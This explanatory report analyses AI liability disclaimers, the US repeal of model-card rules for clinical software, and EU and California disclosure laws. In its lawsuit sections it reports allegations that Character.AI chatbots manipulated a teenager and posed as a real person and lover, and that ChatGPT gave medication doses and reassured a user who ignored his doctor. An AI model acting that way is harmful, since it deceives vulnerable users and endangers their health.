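Defamation law protects people described in false statements. Users who are harmed can bring a failure-to-warn claim against a company that did not tell people about a danger in its product. The details vary between US states, but the plaintiff generally has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger, that ordinary users would not have recognised it, that the warning was missing or inadequate, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. The last point can be hard to prove because people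 in experiments often ignore warnings.

If a plaintiff sues for negligence, the company can defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care. Product liability is strict, so reasonable care is no defence, as The Dispatch explains. But strict liability covers only products, and companies have argued that a chatbot isn't one. The Hangzhou court agreed, classifying generative AI as a service and requiring proof of fault.

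*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised both kinds of claim, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. Character Technologies ran Character.AI, an app for talking with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the company and Google after her son, Sewell Setzer, took his own life. Setzer had started using the app shortly after turning 14, and Garcia alleged that his mental health then declined severely.

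Character.AI told its users that everything the characters said was made up. This disclaimer is clearer than most, and it might well have defeated a claim by someone who had believed a character's advice about tax. Garcia instead alleged that the app was designed to manipulate users and that it "misrepresents itself as a real person" and even as a lover, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. A teenager can know that a character is fictional and still become dependent on it. Center for Humane Technology's *Litigation Case Study*, which takes Garcia's side, adds that the company advertised its chatbots as "AI that feels alive", which would have worked against the disclaimer.

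In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Conway did not find that the disclaimer was inadequate or that the app had caused Setzer's death. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, cautioned that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope.

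Garcia's case ended in a mediated settlement, as KFBK News Radio's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions, so no court will decide those questions in it. CBS News's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reports that other families had also sued. Character.AI sought bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a court filing in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Lawsuits can evidently put a company under severe pressure before any court has ruled on whether its warnings were good enough.

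### ChatGPT's medical advice and the federal inquiry

The suits over ChatGPT's medical advice are at a much earlier stage. *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice* (CBS News, October 2026) describes a new case by David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old Washington man. Rosenthal alleges that ChatGPT helped him select medications, instructed him on doses and reassured him when he chose to ignore his doctor. He says that he was in hospital with mental health problems soon after he started consulting it, and that OpenAI broke California law. His claims and those in the Florida man's suit are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute both the facts and the cause of any harm.

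OpenAI can point out that it tells people not to use ChatGPT's health feature for diagnosis or treatment. A plaintiff could reply that this notice does very little if the model then recommends a dose. Under failure-to-warn law, much would depend on what the user saw during the conversation. Rosenthal's claim would be considerably weaker if ChatGPT had repeatedly told him to follow his doctor's instructions. But if it reassured him about ignoring them, a notice elsewhere in the app would be a poor defense.

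The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed in October 2026 that it had sent subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI. It is examining possible violations of US consumer protection law, which it enforces, and CBS News reported that it had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean that either company has done anything wrong. But the FTC can act against deceptive business practices without waiting for an injured customer to sue, and it could use internal records of safety incidents to compare what a company knew with what it told the public.

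### Broad disclaimers or specific warnings?

A company's lawyers have good reasons to prefer a broad disclaimer. "AI can make mistakes" covers every error, including undiscovered ones, and costs almost nothing to display. If a company instead writes that its model often confuses two particular drugs, an injured patient's lawyer can use the sentence to prove that the company knew about the problem. A patient harmed by a different confusion can ask why the company left it out. General notices also helped the defendants in the Georgia and Hangzhou cases. If such notices win cases, companies have little legal reason to publish the specific caveats that would help users.

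Terms of service strengthen this incentive, because a company can use them to limit its liability and make users responsible for checking the output. The Hangzhou court counted a notice in the user agreement in the company's favour, though only alongside more visible notices. But such terms bind only people who accept them. Walters was mentioned in Riehl's conversation without having agreed to any terms, and patients don't accept the terms of the software that writes their doctors' notes.

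There is also a strong case that specific warnings offer better protection in court. A warning has to be adequate for the danger that caused the harm, and Character.AI's disclaimer was clear but addressed a different danger. The Hangzhou court accepted general notices for a question about a university, but said that professional queries involving personal or property safety require conspicuous warnings at appropriate times and places. In Georgia, a specific limitation helped OpenAI as well as its general disclaimers, since Riehl knew that the model's information ended before the lawsuit began. The Georgia court's view that knowing about errors isn't negligence in itself also makes it less risky for a company to write them down. Keeping quiet is risky too, because a company's internal test results may come out during a lawsuit, and it would then have to explain why it had published only a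 vague notice.

On balance, the argument for specific warnings is more convincing where a mistake can injure someone, because the damages may be large and a court will look closely at what the user was told. It is much weaker for everyday errors. Few people would go to a tribunal over C$650, as Moffatt did, so a company that gives thousands of customers slightly wrong information may never have to defend its disclaimer. The argument is also weaker for AI tools used by lawyers. Courts hold lawyers responsible for every citation, so the makers of these tools have little legal reason to explain which citations are most likely to be wrong.

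Companies can also publish both a specific warning and a vague one, and a cautious lawyer would probably advise it. The specific one might then go into a technical document, where it would be available as evidence but few users would read it. None of these courts had to decide whether a specific warning in an obscure place protects a company better than a vague one next to the answer. Companies will have to guess until a court decides, or until legislators specify what they must disclose and where.

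## The US rule on model cards for clinical software

Since January 2025, the US government has required companies that sell certified patient record systems to supply something very like a model card with each of their predictive tools. It specified what they must disclose and where to put it. The requirement ends on 28 December 2026. One of the government's several reasons for dropping it was that clinicians seldom opened the cards. Some objectors replied that the cards' main readers were hospital purchasing and safety committees.

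### Predictive tools in patient records

A sepsis alert is a typical predictive tool. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients do better when treatment starts early. The software calculates a risk score from information already in the patient's record, such as temperature, heart rate and blood test results. If the score passes a threshold, an alert appears on a nurse's or doctor's screen.

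US regulators call such a tool a "predictive decision support intervention". Alabama HIMSS's *Healthcare Reform* explains that the term covers software that derives relationships from training data and then produces a prediction, classification, recommendation, evaluation or analysis. The result may reach the clinician as an alert, a reminder, a list of patients or a suggested set of orders.

A doctor who sees one alert learns very little about how well the tool works. Suppose a hospital admits 20,000 patients a year and 1,000 of them develop sepsis. An alert that catches 80% of these cases, and goes off wrongly for 10% of the other patients, will produce 800 correct alerts and 1,900 false ones. If it catches only half the cases, because this hospital's patients differ from those in the training data, staff will get 500 correct alerts and the same 1,900 false ones. The share of correct alerts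 falls from 30% to 21%, which nobody on a single ward is likely to notice, but missed cases rise from 200 to 500.

Hospitals have had trouble with real sepsis alerts too. Epic, a large maker of patient record systems, overhauled a popular one in 2022 after criticism of its faulty alarms, according to a STAT article that the California Department of Justice (2026) cites in a letter opposing the repeal.

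### What developers had to disclose

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US Department of Health and Human Services, certifies patient record systems. Certification is voluntary, but hospitals rely on it to take part in some Medicare programmes. Certified software supports the care given by more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians, according to *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*, a government announcement reprinted by Health IT Answers. A condition of certification therefore affects almost every hospital in the country.

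ONC added such a condition in its HTI-1 rule, which it finalised in December 2023 and published in full the following month (ONC, 2024). According to HIMSS's *Decision Support Interventions Criterion for Certified Health IT* (2023), developers had until 31 December 2024 to comply, and ONC delayed some of its other requirements so that developers could concentrate on this one.

The condition required developers to give users access to 31 pieces of information, or "source attributes", about each predictive tool. The descriptions had to be complete, up to date and in plain language. The table groups the attributes by subject and gives an example of a question about a sepsis alert that users might answer with each group.

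| Subject | What the developer had to describe | Example for a sepsis alert |
|---|---|---|
| Origin and output | Who built the tool, who paid for it and what it produces | Does the score mean that the patient has sepsis now or may develop it later? |
| Purpose | Intended use, patients and users | Is it for adults only? |
| Out-of-scope use | Uses the developer advises against; known risks and limitations | Is it unreliable just after surgery? |
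| Training data | The data and inputs, and which patients they represent | Did the data come from hospitals like this one? |
| Fairness | How the developer looked for and reduced bias | Does it miss more cases in some groups of patients? |
| Validation and performance | How the developer tested the tool, and the results | How many cases did it miss at a hospital that had supplied no training data? |
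| Maintenance | Plans for monitoring and updating the tool | Who will notice if it gets worse? |

The entries on out-of-scope use state limitations in the strict sense. Developers had to describe the tasks, situations or patients for which they cautioned against using the tool. They also had to disclose "known risks or inappropriate uses", as the trade publication Healthcare Dive summarised the requirement.

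The other entries make the limitations much easier to interpret. A hospital that knows which patients were in the training data can identify gaps that the developer didn't think to mention. Mitchell and colleagues' original model card covered most of these subjects, but the US rule went further on maintenance. This matters because hospitals may use the same alert for years while their patients and treatments change.

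Developers also had to manage the risks of their tools and keep the information current. The software had to let users fill in the attributes themselves, as Alabama HIMSS notes. A hospital could use this feature to document its own model in the same format.

The rule had a large gap, however. ONC's first draft covered every predictive tool that a certified system "enables or interfaces with". After many complaints that this was too broad, ONC limited the final rule to tools that the developer supplied as part of its certified software, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. This excluded sepsis models that hospitals had built themselves or bought separately, and probably many Whisper-based tools for writing medical notes.

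### The repeal

On 29 December 2025, ONC proposed dropping the requirement, which had been in force for less than a year. ONC's fact sheet, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, stated that the change would "fully remove" the AI "model card" requirements. The proposal, HTI-5, was a deregulatory package that would also have eliminated 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria.

ONC published the final rule on 28 October 2026. It was much more cautious than the proposal, removing only 14 criteria, but it still removed the model card requirement. Developers no longer have to display the source attributes, review and update them, or show certifiers how they manage the risks of their predictive tools (Pennic, 2026, *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*).

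The change takes effect on 28 December 2026. GAO's report to Congress, *Department of Health and Human Services*, gives this date for the whole rule except three amendments, which start on 1 January 2027. ONC had planned to remove the model cards as soon as the final rule took effect and to make several other changes on the January date, according to its *HTI-5 Proposed Rule Chart*. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay on a personal blog about AI and medicine, also gives 28 December for the model cards.

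The government estimates that the rule will save $1.55 billion. This is the present value of saving about $108 million a year forever, from all the rule's changes together. The total is easy to mistake for the cost of the model cards, which feature prominently in coverage of the rule, but some of the savings must come from removing 14 other criteria. The total therefore can't show whether the cards were good value.

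### The government's reasons

The California letter lists the four reasons ONC gave in its proposal for dropping the cards. ONC said that clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use them, and that the savings and other benefits it had expected from transparency had not appeared. It also said that oversight was inconsistent because other technology companies working in healthcare did not have to supply such cards, and that removing the requirement would encourage innovation by reducing the burden on developers.

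Nonalgorithmic summarises the final rule's reasons slightly differently: clinicians rarely opened the cards during care, compliance costs discouraged investment, and algorithm safety was a matter for both the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, and a federal rule against discrimination in healthcare.

The point about inconsistent oversight is a good one, because companies had to document a sepsis alert sold as part of a certified record system but not a similar alert sold separately. But ONC caused this inconsistency by narrowing its own rule, and the inconsistency could have been a reason to cover more tools, if ONC had the power to do so.

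The argument about other regulators is weaker. Nonalgorithmic points out that many predictive tools in patient records fall outside the FDA's review of devices, so they are left to the rule against discrimination. That rule may help if an alert works worse for Black patients than for white ones, but it is unlikely to help if the alert misses half of sepsis cases in every group.

The cost of the cards is harder to judge because they have no separate estimate. Writing a description once is cheap for a developer that has already tested its tool, but testing the tool at outside hospitals and updating the results costs much more. In its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC argues that the package as a whole will give developers more time for what hospitals need and make it easier for new companies to enter the market. Both benefits are plausible. Small companies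 in particular may struggle with paperwork that a large company can give to its compliance department.

California also objected to ONC's reliance on presidential orders that favour deregulation. Its letter cites court decisions holding that such orders don't excuse an agency from justifying a rule on its merits. The claim about readers is therefore especially important, because it is the reason that depends most directly on how people used the cards.

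### Who opened the cards?

ONC wrote in its proposal that there was no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or changed a source attribute. In *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability*, the law firm Reed Smith described this part of ONC's argument as a lack of demonstrated clinical utility.

The claim includes administrators, so ONC did consider that people other than clinicians might read the cards. But the claim is only about what was public, and hospitals have little reason to publish records of who opened which screen. The cards had also been compulsory for only a year. The final rule reportedly states that clinicians rarely opened the cards, but that doesn't follow from the claim. Establishing it would require a count of how often they did, and Nonalgorithmic's summary gives no figure.

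Still, the statement about clinicians is probably true. A nurse who gets a sepsis alert has to decide quickly whether to call a doctor or order a blood test, and will rarely stop to read about training data. Nonalgorithmic, which opposes the repeal, agrees that few clinicians read the cards at the bedside.

There is also little evidence that other people used the cards. The California Department of Justice began asking hospitals about their algorithms in August 2022. Many replied that they relied on the seller's assessment that a tool was ethical and unbiased, and that they knew little about how it worked because the details were proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. The department concluded that hospitals needed the kind of information the cards contain.

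These answers show that hospitals needed information, but they are weaker evidence that the cards provided it. The inquiry began more than two years before developers had to supply the cards, so the early answers describe the problem the rule was meant to solve. If hospitals were still giving the same answers in 2026, the cards could equally have been failing.

California also cites the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies. In March 2025 the coalition collected more than 150 survey responses from members, and about 90% rated transparency in AI as important. Support was particularly high for publishing models' limitations and risks. However, people who join such a coalition and answer its survey are more likely than most to care about transparency, and rating it as important didn't commit them to anything.

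The coalition's own model cards are somewhat better evidence. According to the California letter, 36 health systems introduced them in 2025, including Kaiser Permanente and UMass Memorial, and large organisations don't usually add paperwork for no reason. But the number of adopters doesn't show how many have rejected or restricted a tool because of a card. Supporters of the repeal could also cite this example, since it suggests that hospitals can get model cards without a federal rule.

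### The committee as reader

A large majority of commenters on the proposal opposed removing the cards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Some argued that the cards' real readers were the hospital's governance, purchasing and safety teams. This is the strongest objection to the repeal, because it holds even if ONC is right about clinicians.

These teams can use the information to decide whether to buy a sepsis alert, which wards will use it, how high to set the threshold and when to turn it off. If the card states that the developer never tested the alert on children, the hospital can disable it on the children's ward, and the nurses there don't need to know about the caveat.

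Committees also have more time than a nurse during a shift, and can call on a statistician. Above all, they can compare the card with the hospital's own results. In the earlier example, the card said the alert should catch 80% of sepsis cases, and a committee that had read it could discover that the alert was catching only 50%. A doctor on one ward would have seen too few cases to detect the difference.

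The government was unclear from the beginning about who was meant to read the cards. When it announced the 2023 rule, it said the information would let "clinical users" assess algorithms for fairness, validity, effectiveness and safety, so ONC could fairly say in 2025 that the cards had not reached their original intended readers. But assessing an algorithm's validity takes data on many patients, which is a job for a committee. According to Healthcare Dive, the rule called for access by "a limited set of identified users", which also suggests that ONC didn't expect every nurse to read the cards.

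One of California's examples shows what a committee might do with the information. A 2019 study in *Science* examined an algorithm that hospitals and insurers across the country used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm used healthcare costs as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients often have less access to care, so their costs tend to be lower, and the algorithm underestimated how ill they were. A doctor would have seen only a low score for one patient, but a committee that knew the score was based on costs could have asked whether costs were a good measure of need.

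But the committee would have had to think of that question. The developer might not have known about the bias either, and so could not have disclosed it on the card. The rule could only encourage developers to look for such problems.

Another of California's examples gives less support to model cards. The University of California San Francisco reported bias in an algorithm that predicted which patients would miss their appointments, so that clinics could book someone else into the same slot. Poorer and marginalised patients were double-booked more often than others. A card that accurately described how well the algorithm predicted missed appointments would not have prevented this, because the problem came largely from how the clinics used the predictions. They could have used the same predictions to offer those patients a reminder or a lift.

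### Can an unopened card do any good?

Opening rates are a poor measure of how much a card helps a committee. Suppose the committee at the hospital with 20,000 admissions reads the sepsis alert's card once a year. That one reading could lead the hospital to change the alert's threshold for every patient it admits. But the alert goes off 2,700 times in that year, so the card's opening rate would be only about 0.04%.

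Even that one reading might not appear in the software's records. A committee member could read a printed copy, or the developer's sales staff could send the same information by email. The records could also suggest a reading that never happened, because a member could open the card to complete a checklist and approve the tool without reading it.

A card can also influence the developer before anyone reads it. A developer that must describe how it tested a tool at outside hospitals has a reason to run the test, if only to avoid reporting that it didn't. Writing the description may also alert the developer's managers to a weakness. If a patient is harmed, a court or regulator can use the card to establish what the developer had disclosed, though most cards will never be needed for this purpose.

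ONC's inference is therefore unjustified, because it assumes that the cards could help only by informing clinicians during care. The critics' argument also has a similar weakness. They have shown several ways the cards could help hospitals, but the surveys and letters they cite don't show how often this happened.

The argument about committees also supports a different rule from the one that ONC repealed. If the main reader is a committee, developers could send the hospital a document before it buys the tool and again after each major update, instead of building and maintaining a screen inside the clinical software. That would preserve most of the benefit for purchasers and probably cost less. California similarly urged ONC to revise the cards if some hospitals found them hard to use. ONC acknowledged the value of transparency, according to Nonalgorithmic, but removed the requirement entirely.

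### What evidence would settle the question

Access logs would be a useful start if they separated clinicians from committee members and covered the months when a hospital was choosing a tool. Committee minutes would be better. Researchers could ask a sample of hospitals for their last ten decisions about predictive tools and check how often information from a card led them to reject a tool, restrict it to certain wards or ask for more tests. If this almost never happened, the critics' main argument would be much weaker.

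An experiment could test this more directly. Researchers could give committees from different hospitals sales material for several tools, some with a known weakness, such as poor results in older patients. Half of the committees, chosen at random, would also get the cards. The researchers would then count how many committees noticed the weakness and how many turned down good tools. The second count is necessary because the experiments on warnings showed that a caveat can also make people reject something useful.

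Researchers could also learn from the repeal. From 28 December, some hospitals will presumably require the 31 attributes in their contracts and others won't, so researchers could compare the two groups' missed cases and false alarms over the next few years. The comparison would be imperfect, since hospitals that insist on the cards probably also monitor their tools more carefully. Following the same tools at the same hospitals from before the repeal would make it more convincing.

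None of these studies would measure the effect on developers. That would require finding out whether companies ran more outside tests when they had to report them, and whether they stop testing now that the requirement is gone. If testing declines after the repeal, the cards were doing some good even if hospitals hardly read them.

Nonalgorithmic describes a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. Records that a campaign group obtained through a lawsuit showed that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The clinicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that the AI had not. The AI wasn't necessarily wrong that often, since its designers may have wanted it to approve only clear cases and leave the rest to people. No model card written before the pilot could have contained these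 figures, so they are a better argument for monitoring a tool in use, which HTI-1 also asked developers to plan for, than for describing it at the time of sale.

### After 28 December

Hospitals can still ask for the information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into purchase agreements and to require them again with every update. A large health system with its own AI committee can probably do this, but a small rural hospital may have nobody to draft the request and little influence over a company that supplies its entire record system.

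Hospitals may also find it harder to compare tools. The federal list gave every covered developer the same questions. If each hospital writes its own list, a developer may have to answer dozens of slightly different questionnaires, and some of the savings from the repeal will disappear. The federal list is still public, so hospitals could avoid much of this by continuing to use it.

Existing cards may stay in the software for some time because nobody has to remove them, but federal certification will no longer require anyone to update them. A sepsis alert could change substantially while its card still shows the old test results, and a hospital committee might trust those results more than a salesperson's claims. Hospitals that keep using the cards should check that each one describes the version of the tool they are running.

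## What EU and California law require developers to disclose

The European Union and California have broader disclosure laws than the US government, which is dropping its model cards for clinical software. The EU's AI Act will require a detailed statement of limitations for some high-risk systems, but not before December 2027. It already requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to explain their models' limitations to companies that build on the models. Neither the AI Act nor California's SB 53 requires these developers to publish the limitations.

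### Instructions for high-risk systems

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act from the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists high-risk uses, including filtering job applications, watching for cheating in exams and identifying people by their faces. AI in products such as medical devices can also be high-risk.

The company that sells a high-risk system under its own name is the "provider", and an organisation that uses it is the "deployer". If a police force buys face-search software, the seller is the provider and the police force is the deployer. People who use AI outside their work don't count as deployers.

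According to the European Commission's *Article 13*, the provider must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear" and that cover the system's "capabilities and limitations of performance".

The instructions start with the provider's contact details and the system's intended purpose. The Act defines this purpose by what the provider writes in its sales material as well as its technical documents. A company that advertised its software for identifying suspects would therefore struggle to argue that it was meant only for finding missing people.

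The provider must also state the system's levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, how it measured them, and which known or foreseeable circumstances may change them. For face search, these circumstances would include poor images and the size of the photo collection. This is a much stricter standard than OpenAI met in its Whisper model card, where it warns that the model may invent text but doesn't state how often this happens.

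The provider must also describe circumstances that could put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk, including under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act's definition includes predictable honest mistakes that fall outside the intended purpose, whereas misuse in a company's usage policy usually means something like fraud. In Christopher Gatlin's case, for example, a detective searched with a blurry picture of a man in a surgical mask. A provider can't omit such a failure just because its manual tells people to use clear pictures.

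Some items are required only where relevant, including performance for particular groups of people, specifications for the input data, and help with interpreting the output. For face search, these could include error rates by skin type, a minimum image quality, and an explanation that a score of 99% doesn't mean a 99% chance of a correct match. This flexibility is sensible for systems that don't assess people, but a provider with poor results for one group might argue that a breakdown by group was not "appropriate".

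The other items are about running the system. Providers must describe the arrangements for human oversight, any changes they planned in advance and the hardware the system needs. They must also state how long the system is expected to last, how often it needs maintenance and, where relevant, how to collect and read its logs.

Article 13 covers only what the provider must tell the deployer. The police force, as the deployer, still has to pass the warnings on to the officer who runs the search.

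### What the EU postponed

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for standalone systems such as face search, but the EU postponed them in amendments known as the digital omnibus. These took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts.

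Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that the EU wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before they had to comply. This is reasonable, because two companies can measure accuracy differently and publish figures that nobody can compare.

Some older systems may never need the instructions. If a company starts selling a hiring tool before December 2027, Article 13 will apply only if the tool's design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if they don't change. The Commission can also limit the duties for medical devices and several other kinds of product where existing law gives equal or better protection.

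### What makers of general-purpose models must tell their customers

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until August 2027 to document models that were on the market before then. The European Commission's *Article 53* sets out what each kind of reader gets:

- The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation that includes test results. So can national authorities.
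- Companies that intend to build the model into their own systems must get documentation that gives them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model.
- The public gets a summary of the content used for training.

A company planning a medical app should therefore be able to learn from OpenAI that GPT-6 Astra is unsuitable for CT scans, but Article 53 does not give the doctor or the patient the same right.

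The detailed list of what app makers must receive, the European Commission's *Annex XII*, is less demanding. It covers the model's intended tasks, the kinds of system it can go into, its usage policies, release date, architecture, size, licence, technical requirements, input and output formats, and data. It has no entry for limitations or test results. The list is only a minimum, so a developer could complete every entry and still break the law by leaving customers with a poor understanding of the model's limitations. But it is much harder for a regulator to judge whether customers have a "good understanding" than to check whether a developer has stated the number of parameters.

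The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can use to show that they comply. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form for the documentation. The form, which is also available separately as the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, has no field for limitations either.

Some fields that would help customers infer a model's limitations go only to the authorities. One describes the subjects, regions and languages in the training data, and another describes the developer's efforts to detect bias in it. A company building an app for Polish patients would want to see the first field, but it would instead learn whether the data was text or audio, whether it came from sources such as web crawling, and how the developer cleaned it.

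Developers who sign the Code agree to give customers, on request, further information needed to understand the model's limitations, normally within 14 days and subject to protections for trade secrets. The Chinese journalist 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that companies can also complain to the AI Office about inadequate documentation. These rights are useful to a company that already suspects a problem, but one that has never heard of speech models inventing text during silences is unlikely to ask about it.

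Under the Code, people who fine-tune a model and become responsible for the new version need to document only what they changed. They must name the original model on the form, which at least helps customers find its caveats. They must also list the models they used to generate training data, but only the authorities receive that list, so the form only partly addresses Chae and colleagues' complaint about undisclosed ancestry.

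Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties if they publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and usage. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most advanced models. Since most popular open-weight models have permissive licences, the exemption may well cover many of the cards that Chae and colleagues criticised.

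### Signatories and enforcement

In September 2026 the European Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta had refused to sign, saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI" (Euronews, 2025).

Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting them. They also don't get the legal certainty that signatories do, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

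The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

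The AI Office is unlikely to prioritize everyday limitations. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes the office's work so far as mainly about severe risks from the most advanced models, and says the office prefers discussions with companies to formal action. An app maker that gets a vague answer about hallucination from a model developer may therefore have to wait for the office to act.

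### The intended purpose of a general-purpose model

The Act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose. The definition works well for a sepsis alert, whose purpose is to identify patients with sepsis. GPT-6 Astra can write code, translate a contract or read a photographed receipt, so it has no single purpose to measure its performance against.

OpenAI can describe the model's uses in two ways on the Code's form, in a recommended 200 words. One is to list the intended uses, and the form's examples include "productivity enhancement" and a "variety of natural language tasks". Almost any request would fit these, so a customer would learn nothing from them about the model's weaknesses.

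Alternatively, OpenAI can list the uses it restricts or prohibits. Its usage policy bans automating high-stakes medical actions without human review, so OpenAI could complete this field by citing that ban, without disclosing that the model is unsuitable for CT scans. The next field covers the kinds of system that the model should or should not be part of. The CT-scan caveat would fit better there, but the developer can again choose to list only suitable systems.

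A model's purpose becomes definite when another company turns it into a product. A company that builds a product to rank job applications with GPT-6 Astra will be the provider of a high-risk system and will eventually have to write instructions with accuracy figures. OpenAI can't supply those figures because it doesn't know which jobs or languages are involved. The company will have to run its own tests, and a good account of the model's known weaknesses would help it decide what to test. A recruiter who pastes applications into ChatGPT won't get instructions written for recruitment.

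However, developers can describe many limitations without knowing the user's purpose. OpenAI's guide to image input warns that the company's models may misread rotated text, and that warning is as useful to someone reading receipts as to someone reading contracts. The form should therefore include limitations, even though open-ended uses are a good reason not to demand a complete list of purposes.

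### California's transparency reports

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. An analysis for the California State Assembly called it "very light-touch". The law applies to developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. It doesn't require a report for models below that threshold, however many people use them.

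Developers must publish a transparency report on their website before or at the same time as they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the report to contain:

- the developer's website
- a way for people to contact the developer
- the model's release date
- the languages it supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
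- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

California law requires developers to disclose something like a model's appropriate and inappropriate uses, but not its limitations. Companies had promised to report both in the White House commitments of 2023.

Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risks, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their published safety framework. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. If a model gave thousands of people wrong drug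 doses in separate conversations, the harm would not meet this definition.

SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements, but only those about catastrophic risk or a large developer's compliance with its own safety framework. A misleading claim about how often a model hallucinates would be a matter for consumer protection law or the courts.

Developers can include the required information in a system card. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 includes far more than SB 53 requires, such as the finding that the model misjudges how new a research idea is. For a frontier model, SB 53 would require Anthropic to summarise its assessment of the weapons risk, but Anthropic could have left that finding out of the summary and still complied.

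### Public disclosure and disclosure to deployers

The table compares the two laws, with the EU's rules for high-risk systems and general-purpose models in separate columns.

| | EU: high-risk systems | EU: general-purpose models | California: frontier models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main readers | Organisations that use the system | Companies that build on the model; authorities on request | Anyone |
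| Limitations | Required, with accuracy figures | Required in general terms | Not required |
| Uses | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Intended tasks and usage policy | Intended uses and restrictions |
| When due | With the system | When the model goes on the market, then kept up to date | By release, and again after substantial changes |
| Start date | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 |
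| Penalty | Fines imposed by member states | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers only |

The EU could fine a developer with a turnover of $10 billion up to $300 million, which is 300 times California's maximum for a single violation.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the AI Act, which it says requires disclosure directly to regulators. This description omits the companies that build on the models, the only readers Article 53 entitles to an account of the models' limitations.

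A developer can give those companies, such as medical app makers, far more detail than would fit on a public page, and may be more candid if injured users' lawyers are less likely to see it. But outsiders can't check whether the documents are any good. Researchers could count the missing caveats on Hugging Face only because the cards were public. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation but doesn't require it.

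The public will be able to learn more about high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires providers to file their instructions for use in an EU database, so rejected job applicants who knew which software had screened them out could look up its known weaknesses. Providers don't have to file instructions for systems used in law enforcement, migration or border control, and *Article 49* allows only the Commission and certain national authorities to see the database's restricted entries. Someone arrested after a false face match would therefore have to get the instructions another way, perhaps through a court.

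### Cost, trade secrets and attackers

Meta said the Code restricts innovation, and xAI considers the Code's transparency and copyright rules harmful, according to Outlook Business (2025).

The paperwork is fairly modest. The recommended lengths in the Code's form add up to about 3,000 words, of which roughly 1,100 go to companies that build on the model. The system cards that the leading companies already publish are much longer. Testing costs much more than paperwork, especially for a small company that needs accuracy figures for a high-risk system. Cost is therefore a serious objection to requiring new tests, but a weak one to requiring developers to write down failures they have already found.

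Article 53 protects trade secrets in the documents that customers receive, and California lets developers redact them from their reports. California's approach is better in one respect, because developers must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. Article 53 doesn't require this, so a customer may not know that anything is missing. Most everyday limitations reveal little about how a developer built its model. For example, a competitor can discover that a model misreads rotated text by testing it on a rotated page.

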